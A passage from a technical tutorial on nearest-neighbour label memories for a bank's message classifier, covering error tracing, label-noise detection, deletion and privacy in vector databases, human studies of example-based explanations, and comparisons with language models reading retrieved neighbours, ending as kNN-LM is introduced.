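The second and last causes look alike at first, but the clerk can tell them apart by searching the memory by keyword. If the search finds a relevant message that ranks 300th among the neighbours, the encoder has put it too far away, and if it finds nothing, the memory lacks that kind of case. Wallace and colleagues' test, which removes a word and looks up the neighbours again, will expose a misleading surface feature.

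A bank with many categories can start with the ones its classifier confuses most often. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) describes a way to find them: run the classifier on labelled texts, count how often it gives label B to a text that should have label A, and keep the smallest set of pairs that covers a chosen share of the errors. If the classifier confuses two labels in both directions, the clerks may not agree on the difference, and editing rows won't help until they do.

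### Tracing one error

Suppose the vote gives "failed payment" to the message "The shop cancelled my order but you kept the money". The right label is "refund status". These are the six closest rows, of which the first five vote:

| Row | Stored message | Label | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop cancelled my order, where's my money? | failed payment | 0.15 |
| 2 | Shop cancelled my order, where's my money? | failed payment | 0.15 |
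| 3 | Order cancelled, still waiting for the refund | refund status | 0.21 |
| 4 | The till cancelled my payment to the shop | failed payment | 0.26 |
| 5 | The shop says it has returned my money | refund status | 0.29 |
| 6 | No refund yet for my cancelled flight | refund status | 0.31 |

The count is three to two for "failed payment". All five messages are relevant, so the encoder worked correctly. But rows 1 and 2 are the same message saved twice, and its label is wrong because the customer wants a refund. The clerk relabels row 1 as "refund status" and deletes row 2. Row 6 moves into the top five, and the count becomes four to one for "refund status".

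Deleting row 2 alone would also have corrected the result, by three votes to two, but would have left a wrong label in the memory to distort other votes. A correct label after an edit doesn't prove that the clerk has found the whole cause. It is even weaker evidence if the clerk adds the misclassified message to the memory, because that message then becomes its own nearest neighbour. The bank should test its edits on new messages.

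### Finding wrong labels and shortcuts in a trained network

The same kind of reading works on neural classifiers. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, after training both to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For every training pair, they stored the opening marker's vector from the last layer. They then rescaled each dimension of the vectors to have the same average and spread across the collection, and found neighbours by straight-line distance.

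To test whether neighbours reveal wrong labels, researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% of 1,666 training pairs. They trained BERT on the result, ran it on validation pairs, and flagged the nearest training pair whenever its label differed from BERT's prediction. This works because isolated wrong labels tend to have little effect on a network's predictions, while the nearest pair keeps its own label. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the wrong labels, so a person would read about 145 pairs to find 122 of the 167 errors. The usual alternative, reading the pairs with the highest training loss, required going through about 65% of the data, or some 1,080 pairs, to find as many.

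However, random mistakes are easier to find than real ones. If clerks consistently misunderstand a category, the network learns the misunderstanding, so its predictions match the neighbours' labels and the mistakes aren't flagged. There were also nearly six validation pairs for every training pair, so most wrong labels had a good chance of being the nearest neighbour of at least one validation pair. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong labels by modelling the shape of each class in a network's internal vectors. In one example with medical images, correcting the labels and training further cut test errors by 33.8%.

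Rajani and colleagues also used neighbours to find shortcuts. In one pair, one sentence said that a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumped into the air, and the other said that his feet were not touching the ground. BERT wrongly called this a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs had little to do with jumping, but all were contradictions that mentioned colours. LIME, a method that estimates which words a prediction depends on, confirmed that BERT was relying on the colour words.

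They then trained BERT on a larger set in which people had minimally rewritten each pair to change its label. This fixed the colour error but introduced another shortcut, in which BERT associated "not" with contradiction. Accuracy fell by 10% compared with the smaller set on pairs that contained a negation and whose second sentence followed from the first. Even the corrected prediction about the jumping man is a little suspicious, because its four new neighbours all contain a negation, so it's worth auditing some correct predictions as well as the wrong ones.

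A third experiment tested whether training depends on the examples retrieved as neighbours. Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT from the start. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number of pairs at random. Unlike the removal test in *Wrapper Boxes*, this one included retraining. The result shows that frequent neighbours matter to the network overall. It does not show that a particular prediction depends on its own neighbours, which is what Rajani and colleagues conclude. The drop in accuracy is also a reason to read hubs before deleting them.

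Finally, they let the neighbours' weighted vote replace the network's prediction whenever the network's confidence was below a threshold. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test set | BERT | BERT with vote | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original pairs | 75.7 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SNLI, with rewritten pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| ANLI, deliberately difficult pairs | 47.2 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
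| HANS, pairs built to defeat shortcuts | 52.4 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

Only ANLI shows gains of more than one point. The threshold there was about 0.95, so the vote decided every case unless the network was almost certain. Because these networks are old, the results matter less today than the method of finding errors, which needs only vectors and labels.

### Adding, relabelling and deleting rows

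Relabelling or deleting a row in the memory can only change the labels of messages that have that row among their *k* neighbours. To check an edit, the bank can keep a few thousand past messages, find the ones with that row as a neighbour, and compare their labels before and after the change.

Adding rows takes a little more planning. With *k* = 5 and a plain vote, a new category needs at least three rows close to a message to be sure of winning, so a single example has little effect. Copies of one example would win the vote, but only near that example. The clerk should add messages that describe the problem in different ways, then check that they don't win votes on neighbouring topics. Kassner and Schütze's additions to BERT's datastore work the same way, with text in place of labelled messages.

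If a message is useful but its label is wrong, the clerk should correct the label instead of deleting the row. Wrong labels can do even more damage when a language model reads the retrieved examples. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), correct examples fixed 149 of a model's 1,200 answers and made 14 right answers wrong. Examples with wrong labels fixed 9 of 800 answers and made 277 right answers wrong.

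### What deletion removes and what it leaves

Deleting a row removes its vote immediately, because the classifier counts the labels again for every message. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, tested this on five vector databases, the programs that store and search embeddings. In each of 270 trials, they deleted the top result for a query and repeated the query. The deleted record never reappeared among the first 40 results.

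They also argue that deleted records keep influencing searches, because the average of the top five vectors moved by a median of 0.15 after a deletion. But removing the top result always brings in a replacement, which moves the average even if the deleted record has left no trace. Their control deleted a record from outside the top five, so it needed no replacement. The effect remained after they rebuilt the whole index, as expected if ordinary replacement caused it. With exact search, the results after a deletion are the same as if the record had never existed.

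A deleted vector may still be on the disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and recovered all 500 vectors from its files, because the database had only marked them as deleted. A program that turns embeddings back into text then recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places in 98 short biographies, but almost nothing from intensive-care notes. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, so hiding a record from searches may not be enough. Chakraborttii and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion. A bank with 10,000 rows can write a new file without the deleted row, but the row also has to be removed from backups.

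Deletion also can't remove what an encoder learned from a message in training. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, measured how much this can matter. They attached a datastore to GPT-2 and tried to reconstruct emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, by querying the model:

| Trained on the emails? | Texts in the datastore | Close reconstructions |
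|---|---|---|
| Yes | Emails | 656 |
| Yes | Public texts only | 561 |
| No | Emails | 591 |
| No | None | 0 |

Removing every email from the datastore reduced the reconstructions by only 14.5%, because the trained model could still produce much of the text without them. A classifier that returns only a label reveals far less to an attacker, but its encoder may also retain traces of a deleted message. To remove those traces, the bank would have to retrain the encoder without the message and encode the whole memory again. An encoder that was never trained on the bank's messages avoids this problem.

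### Private texts on the screen

A readable memory creates a privacy risk, because the bank explains one customer's label by showing what other customers wrote. The bank can show the neighbours only to clerks who already have access to such messages, or replace names and numbers before encoding. If it replaces them only in the displayed text, the vectors will still contain the details.

Huang and colleagues tested replacing phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses with random public ones. With the originals in both the training text and the datastore, their attack recovered 54 of them. After the replacements were made in both places, it recovered none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. These details follow fixed patterns, so the researchers could find them automatically, but a message about an unusual illness or a family dispute can identify its writer without containing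 any such pattern.

Deleting the texts and keeping only the vectors would still leave customers exposed, and clerks would lose their explanation. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used embeddings from a commercial OpenAI encoder to reconstruct 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. All these texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a brief message to a bank.

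### Pruning redundant rows

Pruning aims to shrink the memory while preserving its accuracy. Peter Hart's condensed nearest-neighbour rule, from 1968, keeps enough rows that every discarded row has the same label as its nearest kept row. It tends to discard typical messages and keep those near the border between two labels. Wilson's edited rule, from 1972, deletes rows whose label differs from the one their neighbours vote for. These rows are often near a border, where Hart's rule tends to keep rows.

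Condensing and editing can both make the memory less useful to a reader. After condensing, a clerk may see odd borderline messages instead of typical ones. Editing removes mistakes, but it also removes rare exceptions, which language researchers in the 1990s found worth keeping. It's safer to use Wilson's rule to list rows for a clerk to read than to let it delete them automatically.

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A comprehensive exploitation of instance selection methods for automatic text classification*, found that 92 of 100 papers on pruning methods considered only tabular data. Their method, which removes noisy and redundant texts, cut training sets by 41% on average without making the classifiers less effective. However, they pruned data for training neural networks, which, unlike a nearest-neighbour vote, can retain a pattern after most of its examples are discarded.

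A bank with 10,000 rows does not need pruning for speed, but its maintainers should still remove accidental copies. If different customers independently sent the same words, the maintainers could merge those messages into one row that records the count for each label.

### Do people judge better with examples in view?

Faithful neighbours don't necessarily help the people who read them. The most encouraging result comes from people who didn't know the labelling rules well. Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020), in *DEXA*, asked online workers to mark the phrases in medical abstracts that name a trial's participants, treatments or outcomes. Beside each sentence, the workers saw three similar sentences that experts had already marked. Their agreement with experts averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for workers who had only general instructions and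 a few fixed examples. The second group came from an earlier study with a different interface and many more workers, so the similar sentences may not account for the whole difference. The workers also saw no machine predictions that could mislead them.

*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that looks for propaganda in news sentences. It learns 20 *prototypes*, points that each stand for a cluster of training sentences, and labels a new sentence by its distances from them. To explain a label, it shows the training sentence closest to each of the five most influential prototypes. These sentences resemble neighbours, but they are the closest to the prototypes, not necessarily to the new sentence.

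Das and colleagues collected 540 responses on 20 sentences, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly, and told participants that it was wrong half the time. Participants chose among two degrees of yes, two degrees of no, and "no idea", so random clicking would be right 40% of the time. The share of correct answers was:

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 59% |
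| Five random training sentences | 44% |
| Examples and predicted label, classifier always right | 84% |
| Examples and predicted label, classifier right 75% of the time | 67% |
| Examples and predicted label, classifier always wrong | 26% |
| Examples without the label, classifier always wrong | 38% |

The examples helped people when the classifier was right and misled them when it was wrong, even without the predicted label and despite the warning. Weighting these two results by the classifier's accuracy suggests that the examples help more than they harm once it is right more than about 57% of the time. But at 75% accuracy, participants were right less often than the classifier, so accepting its labels would have been more accurate.

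The harm may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Das and colleagues simulated the different accuracies by selecting sentences afterwards, so "always wrong" refers to the ten sentences that the classifier mislabelled. People may also find those ten harder than the full set of twenty, which the 59% covers.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), a Johns Hopkins University study, found a similar influence on a much easier task. In it, 149 people looked at photographs and predicted whether a classifier would correctly recognise each one as baseball or not baseball. After a first round of 20 images, one group also saw the four nearest images according to the classifier's internal features. In the last round, this group averaged 14.3 correct predictions out of 20, against 12.8 for the others. However, the classifier was right on 14 of those 20 images, so always predicting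 success would have scored 14.

Participants also judged for themselves whether each photograph showed baseball. The group that saw neighbours was right 98.9% of the time in the first round, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose images whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary use. Still, if a few misleading neighbours can make people misjudge whether a photograph shows baseball, they could easily sway a clerk choosing between two similar categories.

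Later work on text gives little reason to assume a benefit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Showing two nearest neighbours raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the gain may therefore have come from something other than the content of the examples. The paper also cites a review of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, in which explanations brought no significant improvement overall.

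Asking readers for their opinion isn't enough to establish whether the neighbours help them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI system's help, and they found the source documents more useful than anything else, whether the system's advice was right or wrong. Those documents were evidence about the claim being checked, whereas a neighbour is only a similar case. If people value neighbours just as consistently, we can't tell from their ratings when the neighbours mislead them.

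### A test the bank can run

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a reader might understand: the right label, the label the system will give, and whether the system is wrong. The Johns Hopkins participants got better at predicting the system's label but worse at identifying the right one, so the bank should measure the two separately. Clerks who check labels most need to know the right label and whether the system is wrong.

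The bank could run the test as follows:

1. Choose 40 messages that are not in the memory, 20 that the system labels correctly and 20 that it gets wrong. Have experienced clerks agree on the right labels beforehand.
2. Recruit 20 other clerks. Show each of them the message and the system's label for all 40, and add the neighbours for half. Swap the halves between clerks, so that every message appears equally often with and without neighbours.
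3. Ask for the right label and whether the system is wrong. Record the time taken.
4. Compare the answers with and without neighbours, separately for the cases the system got right and those it got wrong.

This gives 800 answers, or 200 for each combination. Differences of more than about 10 percentage points are unlikely to be chance, but answers from the same clerk aren't fully independent, so detecting smaller differences would require more clerks. Another group could see random stored messages instead of the neighbours, to check that the content matters.

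The two results have to be weighted by how often the system is right in practice, because half the test cases are errors. Suppose neighbours raise the clerks' accuracy from 90% to 96% when the system is right and lower it from 60% to 40% when it is wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, the overall change is

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4 percentage points

If the system is right only 70% of the time, the same neighbours lower accuracy by 1.8 points. If the clerks' main job is to catch the system's errors, the fall from 60% to 40% is a failure even if average accuracy rises. The bank could then ask clerks to choose a label before they see the neighbours, and run the test again.

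## Voting or letting a language model read the neighbours

The bank could show the neighbours to a language model instead of counting their labels. The search stays the same, but a program then writes the retrieved messages and their labels into the model's prompt, adds the new message, and asks for its label. Using labelled examples this way, without changing the model's weights, is called *in-context learning*. In experiments with table rows, Wang and colleagues used a prompt that described the task, numbered the possible labels, and listed eight neighbours from most to least similar. They took the label whose number the model gave the highest probability.

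A language model that reads the neighbours can correct mistakes that voting can't. In the earlier example, the vote labelled "The shop cancelled my order but you kept the money" as "failed payment" because the memory held the same mislabelled message twice. A language model could infer from the wording that the customer wants a refund and answer "refund status" despite the three-to-two majority. But the two mislabelled rows would stay in the memory, and because the answer was right, no clerk would have a reason to look for them.

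### The neighbours no longer fix the answer

When a language model reads the neighbours and chooses the label, the clerk can still see the neighbours but can't work out the result by counting their labels, because it also depends on the model's weights and the wording of the prompt.

Narnoli and Surdeanu report how often a model chooses a different label from the neighbours when they all agree. One of their datasets, SST-2, consists of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. For 231 of the 872 test sentences, all ten neighbours had the same label. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose the other label for 29 of these. Many of its departures from the neighbours' vote were probably improvements, since it was right far more often than the vote on this dataset.

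A language model can also be wrong when it departs from the neighbours' label. In a dataset of prompts labelled offensive or not offensive, 264 texts had ten neighbours that all shared one label, and an early Qwen model gave that label for only 94 of them. Over the whole dataset, the model was right 50% of the time and the vote 78%.

A language model may produce a label that doesn't exist. *TRACER* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked to sort requests into 150 categories, invented seven more, including "pause_music". A vote can only return labels that are in the memory. Wang and colleagues gave their models the same limit by ignoring every answer except the permitted numbers.

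The bank can partly test what the neighbours contributed by running the model again without them. If the label stays the same, it probably didn't depend on them. If it changes, the neighbours mattered, but the test doesn't show which ones or why. The bank could also prompt the model to explain the label, but the same weights would generate the explanation, and nobody can check it the way a clerk can recount five labels.

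### Ten neighbours and three models on text

Narnoli and Surdeanu wanted to know whether a language model that reads examples behaves like a simple classifier with the same examples. There is some reason to expect this. At each position in a text, a language model combines information from earlier positions through a mechanism called *attention*, which gives position i a weight proportional to

exp(q · kᵢ)

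where q is a vector for the current position and kᵢ one for the earlier position. This resembles a weighted vote, though only loosely, because a model has many layers of attention and also does much else with the text.

They retrieved neighbours with Sentence-BERT, using cosine similarity, and gave the same ones to a plain majority vote and to three models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-7B-Chat. All three date from 2024 or earlier. With ten neighbours, the accuracies in per cent were:

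| Dataset and task | Vote | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Qwen | Kappa, vote and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 88 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 0.87 |
| News Category, topic | 82 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 0.67 |
| Implicit Prompts, offensive or not | 78 | 78 | 71 | 50 | 0.33 |
| AuTexTification, human or machine author | 59 | 58 | 54 | 52 | 0.09 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 72 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 0.44 |
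| SemEval-2019, sentiment of tweets | 46 | 70 | 62 | 59 | 0.30 |

The vote matches the language models at classifying AG News articles by topic but trails them by about 20 points at classifying film reviews by sentiment. One would expect this from an encoder that groups texts mainly by topic.

The last column shows whether the vote and the model choose the same labels, which accuracy alone can't reveal. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

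κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On Implicit Prompts, the vote and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 92.7% of texts, which sounds impressive. But both call nearly everything offensive, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 89.1%, and kappa is only

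(0.927 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891) = 0.33

On AuTexTification, voting and a language model that reads the neighbours have nearly the same accuracy but agree on only 56% of texts. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that a vote would reproduce the model's decisions. The two methods behaved almost identically only on AG News.

Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that the two methods agree when the neighbours are relevant. To test this, one of them or a colleague read the neighbours of 50 texts per dataset and marked whether each neighbour was relevant to the task. The share of relevant neighbours ranged from 21% on SemEval-2019 to 79% on AG News. The neighbours of one tweet, by someone about to stream two video games, included complaints about the servers and customer support of one of the games. Across the datasets, the correlation between relevance and kappa was 0.73 with ten neighbours and 0.80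 with twenty. These correlations are suggestive, but with only six datasets even 0.80 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A language model can't easily replace a human reader in judging which neighbours are relevant. GPT-4o-mini marked 97% of the SST-2 neighbours as relevant, while the human reader marked 60%.

### Does in-context learning resemble a vote?

Some theoretical work had proposed that a model reading examples in effect trains a small classifier on them by gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment used in ordinary training. Narnoli and Surdeanu therefore also used gradient descent to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on each text's ten neighbours. They conclude that in-context learning behaves more like nearest neighbours than like logistic regression.

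The evidence for this is thin. Averaged over the six datasets, with ten neighbours and 50 texts from each, the kappas were:

| Model | Agreement with the vote | Agreement with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 0.37 | 0.35 |

With twenty neighbours, Llama agreed more with the logistic regression (0.61 to 0.56). The regression used weighted word counts instead of embeddings, so ten short texts gave it little to learn from. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that a more flexible classifier trained by gradient descent might match the models more closely than either method. For the bank, the mechanism matters less than the large differences between datasets.

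### Eight neighbours and four models on tables

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison on 19 tables of data, about subjects such as steel plates, online shoppers and student dropout. They measured the distance between two rows x and z as

d(x, z) = √( Σ (xⱼ − zⱼ)² + number of categories that differ )

where the sum covers the numerical columns, rescaled so that each has the same spread. Both sides received the same eight neighbours. The vote weighted each neighbour by inverse distance, while the models saw the neighbours in order of distance but not the distances themselves.

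The vote was right on 85.50% of rows on average and the best model, Gemma3-27B, on 85.26%, a difference well within chance. The other three models, Gemma3-12B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, trailed the vote by 1.9 to 3.5 points, and these gaps are statistically significant. A larger memory improved accuracy for the vote and every model. With only 16 stored rows, the vote scored 72.81% and Gemma3-27B 72.73%. No model had a higher average than the vote at any of the seven memory sizes.

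The averages hide a pattern that is more useful to the bank. Wang and colleagues split the results by label consensus:

| Neighbours with the commonest label | Models compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | Three of the four models do better, by up to 3.6 points |
| 5, 6 or 7 of 8 | All four do worse, by up to 9.9 points |
| 8 of 8 | Almost no difference |

When the neighbours split evenly, the vote depends mostly on small differences in distance, so a model that reads the rows could improve on it. When there is a majority, the vote is usually right, and a model that departs from it introduces more errors than it corrects. On the online shoppers dataset, Qwen3-32B corrected the vote on 5.0% of rows but replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer on 14.0%, which lowered accuracy from 88% to 79%. When the neighbours were unanimous, the models rarely disagreed with the vote.

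Distance also matters when the labels are split. Among rows with the closest neighbours, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 8.1 points. Among those with the most distant neighbours, all four models did worse than the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 points. The significance tests cover only the overall averages, so the exact figures for these smaller groups are less reliable than the general pattern.

Wang and colleagues also tried to help the models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B. Writing the rows out as sentences, with or without rules derived from the training data, improved Qwen3-8B, but not enough to beat the vote. Choosing eight examples with a balanced mix of labels from the nearest 32 lowered accuracy by 7.5 and 10.6 points. An even split of labels is a useful sign that a case is difficult, but forcing one replaces close neighbours with more distant ones.

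Having to answer with a single number, without reasoning first or seeing the distances, may have held the models back. The missing distances probably mattered little for the better models. When Narnoli and Surdeanu added similarity scores to their prompts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy changed by at most three points with ten neighbours, although Qwen's rose from 50% to 71% on Implicit Prompts.

### What a model knows without the neighbours

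The two studies seem to disagree about weak neighbours. Models did well on film reviews even though many of the neighbours were irrelevant, but on tables they did worst with the most distant neighbours. This may be because a model can rely on its parametric memory for sentiment but much less for rows of measurements, though neither study tests this directly. Training on many film reviews lets a model judge the sentiment of a new one without examples, but its training data is unlikely to show which combination of 27 measurements indicates a particular fault in a steel plate.

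Narnoli and Surdeanu provide some evidence for the first half. On 50 texts per dataset, they compared each model's answers with no examples to its answers with ten poor ones. On SST-2, kappa between the two conditions was 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.68 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, so the models largely ignored the poor examples. On SemEval-2019, however, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was only 0.13, which means the poor examples changed many of its answers.

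The best evidence that the models knew little about the tables comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues deliberately used a worse search. They converted each row to text and found its neighbours with a Qwen3 encoder instead of the distance formula, and the vote's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.9%. If the models had known much about the tables, they should have held up better than the vote, as they did on film reviews. But Gemma3-12B's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 68.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 82.6% to 58.4%.

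Ordinary knowledge doesn't explain the results on every table. It might have helped Gemma3-27B beat the vote by about three points on a table that rates cars and by more than two on one about student dropout. But the model lost to the vote by six points on a table about diabetes, a subject its training data surely covers extensively.

Some tables do have meaningful column names, categories and text that a language model can recognise. Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) used such tables in *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*. They wrote out each row with its column names, embedded it with a language model, subtracted the average embedding, and took a weighted vote. With up to 32 labelled rows, this did about as well as models built specially for tables. Llama embeddings also gave better neighbours than the raw values did, the opposite of what Wang and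 colleagues found. So the meaning of the columns seems to matter, not whether the data comes as a table or as prose.

Another possible explanation for the film review results is that the encoder was poor at capturing sentiment. Narnoli and Surdeanu used Sentence-BERT without training it on the labels. In tests by El Assadi and colleagues, nearest-neighbour classification of longer film reviews was between 73% and 98% accurate, depending on the encoder. The bank should therefore test whether a better encoder finds better neighbours before it uses a language model to make up for bad ones.

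### A labelled memory against a model without examples

El Assadi and colleagues ask whether a language model can replace an embedding pipeline altogether. For classification, they gave each of 26 encoders a full labelled training set and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. Ten language models received only the names of the labels and a description of the task. Averaged over eight tasks, the best encoder, SFR-2, scored 90.8% and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85.2%:

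| Task | Neighbours, SFR-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| Purpose of a request to an assistant, 60 labels | 86.3 | 84.9 |
| Toxic comments | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Domain of a request, 11 labels | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Bank enquiries, 77 labels | 90.1 | 85.0 |
| Reviews describing something that didn't happen | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| Scenario of a request, 18 labels | 90.5 | 79.4 |
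| Sentiment of tweets, 3 labels | 78.9 | 64.2 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier had thousands of labelled examples, while the language models had none. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a comparison of the two methods as people would typically use them. They add that the leading encoders were trained on data that overlaps with these tasks. The 5.6-point lead therefore doesn't show that a vote would beat Gemini if both had the same neighbours.

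The labels seem to supply knowledge of how a particular organisation uses its categories. In this table, the largest gap is on tweets with three labels and the gap on the task with 60 is small, although El Assadi and colleagues link the gap to tasks with many labels. One bank customer asked "How do I locate my card?" Gemini 3.1 Pro interpreted this as meaning that the card was lost. The dataset's label is the one for cards that haven't arrived yet, and the neighbours include "Where is my card?" with that label. Gemini's interpretation is reasonable, but it had no access to the dataset's convention, which a model that could read the neighbours would probably have inferred.

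El Assadi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash five examples per task, but apparently the same five for every text, so their test doesn't answer this question. With the examples, accuracy barely changed on film reviews, from 97.6% to 97.4%, but fell from 90.0% to 83.8% on toxic comments, from 70.0% to 68.2% on tweets, and from 83.1% to 16.5% on the bank enquiries. Five examples can illustrate at most five of the 77 kinds of enquiry, which may have misled the model about the rest. The paper considers it unlikely that more examples would help, but the test gives little support for that, because retrieved neighbours would usually include the labels most relevant to each message.

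The difference in cost is less disputable. Running the whole benchmark of 37 tasks, most of which were not classification, cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14 cents with SFR-2. The cheapest language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost about $3 and scored 81.9% on classification. These figures exclude the cost of having people label the training data, which for a new task could exceed all the other costs. Much of the language models' cost came from reasoning before they answered. El Assadi and colleagues tried telling Gemini 3 Flash to reason less on three classification tasks, and its accuracy changed by less than one point.

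The other models tested were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.6 in two sizes, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were not among them, and all the leading developers have since released stronger models. Two studies, one by Narnoli and Surdeanu and one by Wang and colleagues, gave retrieved neighbours to small or older models, while El Assadi and colleagues tested larger models without retrieved neighbours. A strong current model with good neighbours, which none of these studies tested, may well beat the vote by more than they suggest, so the bank has to run the comparison itself.

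### How the bank can choose

The bank could decide as follows:

1. Settle whether the label needs a faithful explanation. If the bank must be able to show what determined each label, it should use the vote and send unclear messages to clerks. A language model can still suggest a label to the clerk, who then takes responsibility for it.
2. Count the labelled messages in each category. Where there are too few to win a vote, a language model can work from descriptions of the categories, while clerks check its answers and add them to the memory.
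3. Label the same held-out messages in three ways: by the vote, by a model without neighbours, and by that model with neighbours. If the vote does badly because its neighbours are irrelevant, try another encoder first. If the vote is about as accurate as the model, use the vote for everything.
4. Otherwise, compare the results separately by consensus and distance, and let the model decide only where it clearly does better.

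The studies suggest a starting point for the last step, which the bank's own results should overrule:

| Neighbours | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Close, with a clear majority | The vote |
| Close, but evenly split | The language model |
| Distant | A clerk, who adds the message to the memory |

The last row is deliberately cautious because a model might handle an unfamiliar complaint well by understanding the language, but the bank may not yet have a category for it.

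Earlier, the bank sorted 1,000 messages into 600 clear ones and 400 unclear ones. The vote mislabelled 18 of the clear messages and 100 of the unclear ones. Suppose that 250 of the unclear messages have close neighbours with conflicting labels, and that the vote gets 60 of those messages wrong. A language model corrects 35 of these errors but changes 20 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 45 errors. If clerks label the other 150 unclear messages correctly, the total is 18 + 45 = 63 errors, or 6.3%, compared with 11.8% for the vote alone. The bank pays for 250 calls to the model instead of 1,000.

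The bank should check that the model's gain isn't luck. The model corrected 35 errors and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 15 messages. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(35 + 20) = 7.4, so a gain twice that size is just large enough to take seriously. Had the model corrected only 25 errors, chance could easily explain the net gain of 5, and the bank would have had no good reason to use the model.

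Passing on only the difficult cases can save a lot of money. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a system for educational assessment in which a small model passes a case to a large one when its confidence is below a threshold. This cut costs by 49% with GPT models, 76% with Claude models and 81% with Gemini models. The threshold was the cheapest that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's, although for Claude the true drop in kappa could be up to 0.039. A vote costs much less than even a small language model, so the bank's saving would be close to the share of messages that are never passed to the language model.

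Clerks may find the line between the vote and the model puzzling, because similar messages can fall on opposite sides of it. *TRACER*, which also leaves clear cases to a classifier that needs little compute, reports such pairs so that people can inspect them. Its classifier handled "I returned an item but don't see it on my account?" but left "Why hasn't my return cleared my account?" to the language model. The bank should also record whether each label came from the vote, the model or a clerk, because the neighbours explain only the labels that came from the vote.

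## Adding a memory to next-word prediction: the work of Khandelwal and colleagues

The same kind of vote that sorts the bank's messages can predict the next word from a datastore of word contexts. In a paper posted in 2019 and published in 2020, Khandelwal and colleagues mixed such predictions with those of a language model, which lowered the model's perplexity without further training. They call the combination kNN-LM (LM for "language model").

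### From a text collection to a probability

Building the datastore takes one pass over a text collection. The language model reads the text from left to right and computes a vector f(c) for the context c at each position. A program saves this vector together with the word y that comes next:

datastore = { (f(cᵢ), yᵢ) }

There is one pair for every position i. The collection can be the model's own training text or other text. The model's weights do not change.

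To predict the word after a new context x, the program computes f(x), finds the *k* closest stored vectors, and takes a vote with the exponential weights described earlier, at a temperature of 1:

p_neighbours(y) = Σ 1[yᵢ = y] · exp(−dᵢ) / Σ exp(−dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the squared straight-line distance between f(x) and neighbour i. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to one, an operation known as a softmax over the negative distances.

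The last step mixes this prediction with the model's own, just as the bank could mix its vote with a trained classifier:

p(y) = λ · p_neighbours(y) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y)

Suppose the new context is "Your parcel will come on" and *k* is three:

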